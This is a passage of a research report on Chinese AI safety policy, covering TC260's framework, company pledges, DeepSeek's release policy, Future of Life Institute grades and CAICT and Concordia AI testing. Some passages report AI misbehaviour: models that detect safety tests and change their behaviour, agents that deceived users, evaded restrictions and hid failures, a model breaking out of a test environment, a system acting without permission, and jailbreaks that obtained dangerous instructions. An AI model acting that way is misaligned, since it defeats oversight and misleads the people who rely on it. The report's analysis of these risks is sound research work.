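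The government has also used the framework in its diplomacy. On 15 September, the day after version 3.0 came out, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson cited the framework when journalists asked about American warnings that AI could kill humanity, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Xi was due to visit Washington later that month. Meanwhile, the state newspaper China Daily dismissed calls by American AI executives to slow down as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

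The timing of version 3.0 is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it looks, because TC260 has released every version during the annual cybersecurity week in September, whether or not a summit was approaching. Sheehan and Singer took the release of version 2.0 at this domestic event as one sign that it was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. They still concluded that Beijing gave more weight to development than to risk.

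Other Chinese experts are less worried than the signatories. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control, but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, Chinese experts and people in industry were still mostly concerned with issues such as American chip restrictions, model registration and content rules. Officials who prefer to delay acting on the signatories' warnings can therefore cite respectable expert opinion.

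The sceptical reading explains the binding rules better, while the more hopeful one explains the direction of the framework. Each may be true of different officials. For example, a diplomat might value Andrew Yao because foreigners trust him, while an official at the internet regulator might take his warnings seriously.

The agent standard should provide better evidence than another framework or speech. If its drafters include a test of whether an agent hides its actions or resists being switched off, a concern from the IDAIS statements will have become a legal duty for companies. If they cover only data leaks and access permissions, the signatories' main concerns will appear in the framework but not the standard, as in the first round.

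## Company pledges and safety frameworks

Chinese developers have also made safety promises that no law required. Z.ai signed an international pledge in Seoul in May 2024, 17 companies signed a Chinese one that December, and 13 made commitments on AI agents in February 2026. DeepSeek, which signed the 2024 Chinese pledge, published conditions for its own model releases in December 2026.

### What Z.ai promised in Seoul

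The British and South Korean governments drew up the Frontier AI Safety Commitments for their AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese signatory. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit.

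Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not stay below them. The IDAIS signatories had asked for something close to this in Beijing two months before the pledge, but they had named five red lines, whereas the governments let companies choose their own thresholds.

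Z.ai missed the Paris summit deadline for publishing a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute still found none in July 2026, 17 months later. Z.ai and Concordia AI wrote a document on open-weight models in November, but it gives recommendations to developers in general without specifying when Z.ai would withhold one of its own models.

This counts against the theory that personal ties make companies careful, because Z.ai's chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines and the company had promised two governments that it would write down its thresholds.

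### The Chinese pledge of December 2024

CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, announced the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. Its industry alliance, the AIIA, led the work. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the 17 signatories, and Zhipu was the only one that had also signed the Seoul commitments.

Singer concluded that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because several commitments match and some wording is identical. But the two texts differ on the points that matter most for a dangerous model.

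| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess severe risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | Use red-teaming to find severe threats |
| Thresholds | State when a severe risk becomes intolerable | No equivalent |
| Halting development | Do not develop or release a model whose risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | No equivalent |
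| Publication | Publish a safety framework and explain how the company follows it, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive details | Be open about models' capabilities and limitations |
| Organisation | Make people inside the company accountable | Set up structures responsible for safety |
| Data and infrastructure | Protect unreleased model weights | Follow broader security requirements for data and infrastructure |
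| Open source | No separate commitment | Take appropriate safety measures in open-source projects |
| Research | Support research on the risks | Support research on the risks |

Suppose testers find that a new model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen. A company that had kept its Seoul promises would already have published how much help is too much, and would have to hold the model back if it could not reduce the risk. A company that had signed only the AIIA text would have kept its promise to test, and could release the model as long as it was open about the model's abilities and took whatever safety measures it considered appropriate.

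The AIIA pledge leaves out the two promises closest to what the scientists wanted. Singer suggested that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government was trying to show that it welcomed AI, after a crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. The AIIA pledge goes further than the Seoul one on data and infrastructure security and on open source. The open-source provision matters more in China because so many developers there publish their models' weights.

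### Who wrote it, and what it could lead to

Singer credits the AIIA and CAICT with the pledge and names no individual author. The most likely links between the pledge and the IDAIS signatories are Wei Kai and Hu Naying, two CAICT employees with posts in the AIIA who signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai. But they signed it in July 2025, seven months after the companies signed the pledge, so any work they did on the pledge came before they had endorsed any IDAIS text. Zhipu had just accepted thresholds in Seoul and could also have argued for them, but there is no sign that it did.

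The AIIA pledge's resemblance to the Seoul commitments is also evidence that the scientists' statements were not its main source. The AIIA had a text from two governments that a Chinese company had already signed, so it did not need to consult the Beijing red lines.

The pledge is not binding, though a promise made through a ministry's alliance carries some weight in China. It may also be an early sign of regulation. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and wrote an earlier industry pledge. According to Singer, those recommendations became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

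The February 2026 commitments on agents also came first, and the state's agent policy and its work on a mandatory standard followed later that year. This doesn't prove that the pledge led to the rules, since officials may have planned both. But if pledges do become rules, the lack of thresholds in the 2024 text matters a great deal.

### What the signatories disclosed afterwards

A signatory could keep its promise to test without telling anyone the results. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported, citing one unnamed person, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models internally for such risks. It noted that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not announce their findings. If the source was right, DeepSeek was testing for these risks more than a year before it published a policy on such tests.

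DeepSeek did publish *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, which explains the basic principles of its models to users. The company presented this as a way to reduce the risks of improper use. Such a document helps customers understand why a chatbot makes mistakes, but it cannot replace a test of whether the model can help someone attack a power grid.

Few Chinese companies had published a safety framework by July 2026. METR's late-2025 list of twelve developers with such policies includes no Chinese company. The Future of Life Institute found none from Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek that July. Of these three, DeepSeek has the weakest known ties to the IDAIS signatories, yet it was the one that published a policy for its own models five months later.

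### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a document whose title translates as "Summary of DeepSeek's AI Systemic Risk Management Policy" (IT之家, *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*) in the transparency section of its website. The summary is 12 pages long, according to 程 (2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*).

DeepSeek published a procedure for deciding which models people may download. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) pointed out that the company did not announce that it was closing any particular model. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, arguing that they speed up research, let outsiders inspect a model and allow customers to keep their data on their own computers.

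The policy covers four kinds of risk. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, summarises the company's reasons for choosing them:

- Cyberattacks: AI makes it easier for malicious people to attack computer systems.
- Chemical and biological risks: a model can help with designing and developing weapons.
- Harmful manipulation: a model can use persuasion or deception to change what large numbers of people believe or do.
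- Loss of control: people may no longer be able to steer a model reliably, change it or shut it down.

For each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level. The second question matters most for loss of control, because a model that can deceive its users but never does is a different problem from one that deceives them whenever it helps with a task. Tendencies are harder to measure than abilities, however, because some models can detect when they are being tested.

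### How a model gets its level

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight models and with the frontier models that companies offer only through services they control. It uses this comparison to assign the model a level from L1 to L3 in each risk area.

Suppose that the best open-weight model scores 50 on both cyberattacks and biology, and the best closed model scores 80 on both. A new DeepSeek model scores 60 on cyberattacks and 40 on biology, which puts it at L2 for cyberattacks and L1 for biology. DeepSeek would have to complete the L2 procedure before publishing the weights, even if the model ranked well below its competitors overall. If the model scored 85 on cyberattacks, it would be at L3, and DeepSeek could publish the weights only if its analysis found that the remaining risk was far enough from the red line.

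According to 程, L2 requires DeepSeek to carry out a red-line analysis, apply its safeguards strictly and prioritize those that still work after release. DeepSeek must also test an open-weight candidate without guardrails and consider releasing it in stages. The company's ethics committee must explicitly approve the release.

An L1 model needs no red-line analysis, although 刘 notes that it must still pass the applicable safety assessments. This is presumably because withholding a weaker model achieves little when anyone can download a stronger one. That reasoning holds only if the stronger model was safe to publish. If a competitor has already released the weights of a model that gives criminals serious help, DeepSeek can release a slightly weaker model without checking whether it also crosses a red line.

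DeepSeek has a partial answer to this problem. When it estimates a risk, it records the severity, likelihood and uncertainty, along with the model's "marginal" and "cumulative" contributions. The marginal contribution is what one model adds to the tools people already have. The cumulative contribution should capture a series of additions that each look unimportant alone. But the accounts of the policy don't describe a case in which a large cumulative contribution would move a model from L1 to L2.

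### Testing without guardrails

A company's chatbot has protections outside the model, such as filters that may block a question about nerve gas before it reaches the model or stop the answer before the user sees it. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without these filters. DeepSeek therefore assesses weights and online access separately, so it can offer a model on its website without offering it for download.

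刘 and TechNode report that DeepSeek will test every candidate for open release with these service-level protections switched off. 程 and IT之家 list the test only among the conditions for L2. If the test applies only to L2, a model weaker than its open-weight competitors might avoid it.

Published accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention tests with the filters switched off, but not the tests after hostile retraining that the 2026 Singapore Consensus recommended. A model without filters is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but an attacker could retrain it to comply. If DeepSeek doesn't run the retraining tests, it may underestimate the risk of a model whose main protection is its own refusals.

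Some of the other safeguards have similar limits. DeepSeek promises to check where its training data comes from, filter it, and train its models on high-quality examples. Filtering can still work after a model is published, and the IDAIS signatories recommended it in London. But they meant removing the most dangerous biology, while DeepSeek's promise, as 程 describes it, is general. The company will also prohibit harmful uses in its licences, which may deter a business with lawyers but won't deter an extortion gang.

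### The red-line analysis and who decides

In the red-line analysis, DeepSeek assesses how much risk would remain after its safeguards and how far that is from the level it considers unacceptable. At L3, this gap, called the safety margin, must be large enough, and staff must record it internally. They don't have to convince anyone outside the company, so the rule is much weaker than the safety case that the IDAIS signatories asked for in Venice.

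If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not release the model as planned. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), it can pause the release, use a different version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities. These steps apply to releases, not training. In the extreme case, the Seoul commitments would also require a company to stop developing the model. American companies had recently done something closer to this. 刘 reports that OpenAI paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January.

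DeepSeek's AI ethics committee supervises the policy. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Its members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek needs the committee's approval to openly release any model at L2 or above.

The committee has real authority on paper, but its members all work for the company that wants to release the model, and some of them run the product. Liang Wenfeng, the founder, still controls DeepSeek, and the committee seems very unlikely to block a release he insisted on. An outside member with a vote would be a better safeguard than an expert the committee can choose not to invite.

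Outsiders will be able to check one part of the policy. DeepSeek promises to publish a model card, a short public description, with every release of a general-purpose model. In it, the company will confirm that staff completed the assessment, name the risk areas, summarise the results, including those from outside testers, and explain the decision to release. If the card for its next flagship model leaves these out, DeepSeek will have broken its policy.

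### How it compares with Shanghai AI Lab's framework

Both documents use red lines and require more of a developer as the danger grows. Their risk areas also overlap, although the laboratory divides most of the loss-of-control risk into several tests.

DeepSeek starts by comparing models, which is quicker and easier than applying the laboratory's threat scenarios because engineers already make such comparisons. The scenarios are better for identifying a danger that every leading model shares.

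The laboratory uses "systemic risk" only for harm from many systems or people acting together, while DeepSeek uses it for all four of its areas. If DeepSeek had closely copied the laboratory's framework, it would probably have kept the narrower meaning.

The one direct claim that DeepSeek drew on the laboratory's work comes from 数码风物志 (2026). Its article, *DeepSeek的AI安全红线政策，符合国内的监管要求吗？*, states that the policy's drafters consulted the second version of the framework, along with other research. According to a notice under the article, AI generated the text, and the article doesn't quote the passage it relies on. It is therefore not good evidence for the claim, though the claim is plausible and the policy's wording could confirm it.

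### Where DeepSeek got its ideas

The best-documented link to a signatory is through Concordia AI, whose chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai. 程 reports that DeepSeek commissioned an independent assessment of its V4-Pro-0813 model from Concordia AI, which published it on 25 November, eight days before the policy appeared. DeepSeek was therefore paying attention to people close to the dialogues, although nobody at the company signed any of the first four statements.

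Concordia AI's role as an assessor does not show that it advised DeepSeek on the policy. DeepSeek had probably drafted much of the policy by late November, since it had already set up a committee to run it. The news accounts do not name an author or an outside adviser. The link is promising, and correspondence showing that Concordia AI commented on a draft would be strong evidence of influence.

The risk categories in DeepSeek's policy are closer to those in a European code than to the Beijing red lines. The European Commission published the code, which is for developers of general-purpose AI, in July 2025. It lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's list is the same except that it omits radiological and nuclear weapons. The Beijing red lines do not include manipulation of the public.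 Under the European code, developers should also measure what a model can do and what it tends to do, and allow a safety margin.

DeepSeek has a reason to follow the European code, because the EU's rules for the most capable models apply to any company that offers one there, including those that publish their weights. The scientists may still have had some influence through the code, since Yoshua Bengio, who helped found the IDAIS series, was one of the experts who chaired its drafting. That influence would have come from a Canadian signatory through European regulators, rather than from Chinese scientists persuading a Chinese company.

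DeepSeek's ethics committee looks more like a response to Chinese rules. China's 2023 measures on ethics review in science and technology require organisations doing sensitive AI research to have such a committee, with at least seven members, one chair and some vice-chairs. DeepSeek set up its committee this way. The measures also call for members from outside the organisation.

*И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* treats DeepSeek's policy as a direct result of two changes in China: models had begun to carry out complex tasks on their own, and TC260 had warned in September that the strongest ones might resist being shut down. The timing fits, since DeepSeek published the policy less than three months after the warning. The American example was more recent. According to 程, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced on the Tuesday of the same week that they would slow down for safety reasons,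 though DeepSeek was surely preparing its 12-page policy before then.

DeepSeek's explanation is consistent with several of these causes. According to Delo.ua's *DeepSeek обмежить доступ до своїх найпотужніших моделей ШІ через ризик кібератак*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, the company described the rules as precautionary commitments while global regulation remains unsettled, and will revise them as expert judgement and international agreements develop. DeepSeek's policy could therefore change if the scientists persuaded governments to adopt an international threshold.

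### Policies, teams and announcements

The companies' promises differ in how much they would change a release decision.

| Company | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Announcement, including a promise to write a policy |
| 17 companies | AIIA commitments, December 2024 | Announcement |
| 13 companies | Agent safety commitments, February 2026 | Announcement |
| Z.ai | Framework for open-weight models, with Concordia AI, November 2026 | Recommendations to developers in general |
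| DeepSeek | Risk management policy, December 2026 | Policy for its own models |
| DeepSeek | AI ethics committee | Team with power to approve or refuse some releases |
| ByteDance | New safety department | Team |

A new department like ByteDance's can matter more than a pledge, because its staff are there every day and can find problems the pledge didn't anticipate. It can also consist of former content moderators working under a new name. An outsider would want to know whether the department tests models for dangerous abilities, whom its head reports to, and whether it can delay a launch.

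DeepSeek has answered the last of these questions for its own committee, at least for open weights. 刘 doubts that companies will strictly keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The first serious test will come when DeepSeek has a model at L2 or L3 and a competitor is about to publish a better one.

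## What companies disclose and how their models test

DeepSeek has promised to publish a summary of its safety results with every general-purpose model it releases. Chinese developers have rarely published such summaries, so outsiders rely mostly on tests by other organisations, which have examined different models for different dangers.

### Counting published safety results

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis published a count of 857 Chinese models released by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Of the 31 models (3.6 per cent) with a published safety result, only nine had it at or before launch, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result.

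According to Arab48 (2026), in *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين*, the researchers collected 741 product models and 116 research models, then searched their model cards, release notes and technical reports. They counted a disclosure only if it gave a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful answers, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. A general statement that the company had tested the model was not enough. DeepSeek's public document on its training methods therefore would not count, even though the company writes there that it runs safety evaluations and attacks its own models to find weaknesses.

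The researchers also did not count a main model's result towards its other sizes and versions. A company that released a model in five sizes and published a thorough test of only the largest would score 20 per cent, while a company that released a single model and published the same test would score 100 per cent. For this kind of reason, SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their percentages.

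SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This second finding is harder to dismiss because small variants and old research models don't affect it. But the standard is strict, since a company that published excellent tests in two of the areas would still fail. Tencent's biology result for Hy4 covers only one area.

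The Chinese figure is low, but the study does not show how much lower it is than the American one because, as Reuters noted, it had no comparable figures for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches, but a count that included every small research model from Google might also produce a low percentage.

*Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, a China Media Project opinion piece in Lingua Sinica, pointed out that DeepSeek's own technical papers report a jailbreaking rate up to three times higher than that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a separate risk-control system had resolved the problem. But the China Media Project's researchers used a simple trick, which OpenAI had blocked long before, to get dangerous instructions from the model on DeepSeek's website and from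 Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

### Tests that only the regulator sees

Companies may have tested many of the 813 models privately. Chinese companies have to run a battery of tests and submit the results to regulators, as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explained in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*. In 2023 some companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote the rules and worked through the first approvals. The process has since become more like registration, though it still takes employees many hours.

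Most of that time goes on political and social content, so a company can have a large, busy safety team that has never checked whether its model helps someone make a pathogen. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT found in a November 2025 report that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

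A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication, all dangers that worry the scientists, among the high-risk capabilities of large models. But the clause that specifies what to evaluate covers only assistance with cyberattacks.

### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes its *AI Safety Index* of companies' safety practices twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, sorted into six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six areas. An A is worth 4.0 and an F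 is worth 0.

| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | xAI | Mistral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 2.66 |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | D- | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | F | F | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | D | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | F | F | B |
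| Information sharing | D | D | D- | D | D- | B+ |

The highest grade was only a C+, which went to Anthropic. All three Chinese companies were in the bottom five, but two of them, Z.ai and Alibaba, scored above the American company xAI and the French company Mistral, so nationality alone does not determine a company's grade.

The three graded companies are also a small part of the Chinese industry. Moonshot, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and MiniMax have no grades. The institute chose companies mainly by how their models ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard, in April 2026. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued research.

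### What the flagship models' documents contain

The risk assessment grades matter most here because they cover tests a company has carried out, while the safety framework grades cover what it has promised. For biology and chemistry, the institute found no mention of such tests in the documents for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that it used in its final round of safety evaluations, which is good practice because otherwise the evaluations would cover a different model from the one released. But it published no details of the evaluations.

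The institute again found no risk assessment for cyberattacks from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, a set of tasks in which a model looks for weaknesses in real open-source software, but the institute did not accept this as a risk assessment. Z.ai used the score to show how good its model was at a useful task, while Anthropic used CyberGym as one of several tests of how dangerous its model was. A company with Z.ai's score still has to decide whether the model is too dangerous to release, and Z.ai gave no sign that it had considered this.

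Anthropic's documents for Claude Opus 4.7 are an example of fuller disclosure. Nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tried to get the model to help with known weapons. The company also tested the model on long virology tasks and on whether it could help someone evade the screening of DNA orders. It ran some tests on versions without the usual training to refuse, and stated which safeguards the results required. OpenAI compared how well GPT-5.5 and specialists with doctorates could troubleshoot laboratory work.

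None of these nine companies ran a human uplift trial on the models the institute assessed. Such a trial measures how much a model helps people with a task by comparing those who use it with those who don't. Almost none of the companies had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. A Chinese company that copied the best American practice would therefore still fall short of the independent audits that the IDAIS signatories have wanted since 2023.

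The graders also wrote that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected China's regulatory environment and did not show independent safety leadership. They called leaving everything to government guidance "complete passivity" in the face of highly advanced AI. If they are right, regulation explains more of these companies' safety work than the scientists do.

### Who the graders are

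Two of the seven graders, IDAIS signatory Zeng Yi and IDAIS co-founder Stuart Russell, belong to the group whose influence this report examines. Two more have weaker links to that group. Robert Trager directs the Oxford initiative that co-hosted the London meeting, and Tegan Maharaj co-wrote the 2025 Singapore Consensus.

The institute selected its panel for expertise and for having no conflicts of interest, and there is no evidence that any of the four favoured a company. But people who have asked developers to test for loss of control will probably mark down a developer that does not. The index is therefore a reasonable measure of how far companies do what the signatories want, but a less neutral measure of how safe their models are. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether Zeng graded Z.ai differently from the others. Axios' *AI companies retreat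 from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk.

The institute also relied mostly on public information and could not verify what companies told it. It sent them a 35-question survey to fill the gaps, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company to reply. DeepSeek's F could therefore mean that the company does little safety work or that it does not disclose the work it does. The South China Morning Post's unnamed source said in 2025 that DeepSeek was testing for frontier risks internally, which would support the second explanation.

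The evidence also predates much of what the companies did in 2026. The graders could not consider Z.ai's November framework for open-weight models or DeepSeek's December release policy. DeepSeek's policy would probably raise its F for safety frameworks, but it should not change the F for risk assessment until the company publishes test results.

### CAICT's tests of coding models

When a company doesn't publish test results, a testing organisation can run the model itself. In July 2025 CAICT tested 15 open-weight coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. The testers asked the models to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain what a piece of code does. They looked for ordinary mistakes and for help with attacks.

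CAICT rated one model as a "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. The results were worst when the models wrote code from a description:

- People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts.
- In 9.5 per cent of cases the code could cause real harm without any changes.
- The models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of the more advanced attempts to trick them.

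When the testers asked for malicious changes to existing code, the models resisted 53.7 per cent of the time.

A cyberattack requires more than working attack code. At about the same time, Shanghai AI Lab and two partner institutions tested seven frontier models on more realistic networks, in a benchmark called PACEbench. The models managed some simple tasks but did much worse when they had to move through several computers, and none got past real defences such as web application firewalls. Both sets of results are dated, and current models may not fail in the same places, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 has now broken out of a British test environment.

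Most of CAICT's results are anonymous, as ChinAI pointed out, so outsiders cannot tell whether Zhipu's four models did better than DeepSeek's two, the comparison that would matter most for judging the signatories' influence. CAICT also reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at three times the usual rate when testers tried to lead it astray, but did not name the model. It did name DeepSeek's R1 in a joint test with Ant Group, but that test was about content control, and found sensitive content in 6 per cent of the model's reasoning.

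Anonymity may be necessary to get companies to cooperate. CAICT works with the AIIA to recruit them, and fewer might volunteer if a bad result appeared under their name. But anonymity also removes most of the pressure that a bad result could create, since customers and journalists don't know which company got it.

### CAICT's priorities and its 2026 tests

CAICT's Wei Kai and Hu Naying signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai in the same month as the coding tests, but CAICT must have planned the tests earlier. CAICT's November 2025 report came out four months later, so it is better evidence of what happened after the signing.

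CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology, which is why it gave loss of control only medium-to-low priority, though the Shanghai signatories had already seen signs of it in existing systems. CAICT did include models' resistance to alignment among its frontier risks, and it called for long-term monitoring and preparation. But it did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, even though its president had publicly stressed their importance. Although two people from CAICT had signed, the organisation evidently did not adopt the signatories' priorities.

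CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of tests in 2026, with evaluations in June and July, followed by certificates and published results. ChinAI highlighted tests for coding models, AI agents and AI smartphones, and a measure of how much coding an AI system does on its own. That measure could be relevant to loss of control if it shows how far people have handed over development to the system, but CAICT's announcement gave few details.

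Companies have a commercial reason to take part because they can show the certificates to customers. For the same reason, they are likely to enter the models they expect to pass. The new round may therefore be better evidence of what Chinese companies can do when they prepare for a test than of how the most widely used models perform.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI tracks models from the same companies over time, so it can show changes that a single round of tests can't. Its platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It scores models on both capability and safety, and its risk index takes both into account. A new model that knows much more virology than the previous one but refuses dangerous questions just as often therefore has a higher biological risk.

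*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a summary of the platform's findings in 2025, reports that the highest risk index reached by any model rose over the previous year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. Because this measure tracks only the riskiest model so far, it cannot fall, and a single careless release can raise it while most models improve.

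Trends for individual companies were more mixed. Cyberattack, biological and chemical risks from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then fell. Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier in biology. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low-risk throughout, while xAI's Grok became sharply riskier for loss of control. Reasoning models were far more capable than others but about equally safe. Most leading developers now train them, which partly explains the overall rise in risk.

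In May 2026 Concordia AI published first-quarter results showing that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating, according to AI Safety in China. Customers and regulators care about safeguards against misuse, especially against cyberattacks, but fewer of them ask whether a model would deceive its developer. One would expect this split if companies were responding to pressure from those groups, and it counts against the idea that they had taken up the scientists' concerns as a whole. The London statement was mainly about misuse, but it cannot explain the improvement because the scientists met in April, after the quarter had ended.

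In August, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched the second version of the platform less than a month earlier, so some of the rise may come from new tests or a new scoring method. But capabilities increased quickly in the first half of 2026, so a real rise would be unsurprising.

Concordia AI has worked with both Z.ai and DeepSeek and has reasons to keep good relations with them, so it is not a detached observer. But it probably would not have reported that safety against loss of control was stagnating if it wanted to flatter them. Its figures are also easier to compare over time than those in Shanghai AI Lab's two reports, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, because the lab changed many of its tests between them.

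### When a model notices the test

The International AI Safety Report's warning that models can recognise a test applies to Chinese models too. Neo Research is one of the few independent groups that regularly run safety tests designed for Western models on Chinese ones. It found that some Chinese models change their behaviour when they recognise a test, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

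A model's ability to notice tests undermines some results more than others. If CAICT's testers get working attack code from a model, the model can write attack code, whether or not it noticed the test. But tests for loss of control depend heavily on good behaviour that a model may show only because it has noticed the test, so the stagnation Concordia AI found could be hiding a decline. Reuters also reported in the autumn that Chinese AI agents deceived users, evaded restrictions and concealed their failures in tests, much as American systems have done.

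### Do companies with closer ties do better?

Z.ai has the closest ties to the signatories and DeepSeek has some of the weakest. Z.ai scored 0.88 on the institute's index and DeepSeek 0.47, a difference in the direction the theory of personal influence predicts.

But little of that difference comes from testing for the dangers the scientists described. Both companies got an F for risk assessment and for existential safety. Z.ai did better on safety frameworks, information sharing and current harms, where benchmark scores count for a lot. Neither company had published a safety framework by June. Companies without one could still get some credit for signing commitments, and the graders gave Z.ai and Alibaba a little more for having dedicated safety teams.

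The information-sharing grade has a similar problem. Three of its ten indicators are whether a company joined the Seoul commitments, endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and answered the institute's survey. Z.ai joined the commitments and answered the survey, and its chief executive signed the statement. Signing commitments and statements raises the grade, so researchers can't use it to test whether companies that sign them behave better.

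Alibaba is a better comparison than DeepSeek. Nobody from Alibaba signed any of the first four IDAIS statements, yet it scored 0.87. Z.ai scored 0.01 higher, but only because the letter grades don't show the exact averages; Alibaba's letters match Z.ai's in five areas and are higher in the sixth. The graders also found Alibaba more open than its peers about its models' tendency towards misalignment, which was the main subject of the Shanghai statement. They thought the company had dealt properly with an incident in which one of its systems acted without permission. This looks more like engagement with loss of control than anything they credited to Z.ai.

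The changes over time don't support the theory either. Z.ai and DeepSeek both had a D in the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence up to 8 November 2025. Z.ai then fell to a D- and DeepSeek to an F, while Alibaba stayed at a D-. The institute added two indicators on current harms between editions, so a small fall may not mean that a company became less careful. Concordia AI's earlier results count a little more against the theory, because the companies whose models became safer against misuse in 2025 were DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax, none of which had an employee among the signatories.

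Z.ai has done more since June. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) described a "billion-dollar interpretability bet" by the company. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, which might one day help them notice a model that is hiding its intentions. Few customers would ask for such research, so if Z.ai spends the money, that will be better evidence of conviction than a signature. However, one of the institute's graders was sceptical of the approach in general, arguing that "detection is not prevention". In October, AI Safety in China covered DeepSeek's work on stopping agents from finding shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task.

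With so few companies, a ranking would prove little even if all the grades were perfect. The index includes three Chinese companies, so Z.ai would come first by chance one time in three. SemiAnalysis covered nine, and employees of three of them (Z.ai, ByteDance and StepFun) have signed an IDAIS statement. Those three would take the top three places by chance only one time in 84, so such a result would be worth explaining. But SemiAnalysis does not consider its percentages suitable for a ranking, and the three companies differ from the others in many ways besides their employees' signatures.

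A comparison over time would be more informative, and researchers could make one without either company's permission, because anyone who has kept a copy of the older open weights can still run them. They could run the same tests for deception and self-replication on models that Zhipu and DeepSeek each published before and after the Beijing statement of March 2024. They would have to allow for the newer models being more capable. If Zhipu's models improved more than DeepSeek's after Zhipu's chief executive signed, and no other change at Zhipu explained it, that would be the first good evidence for the theory from the models themselves.

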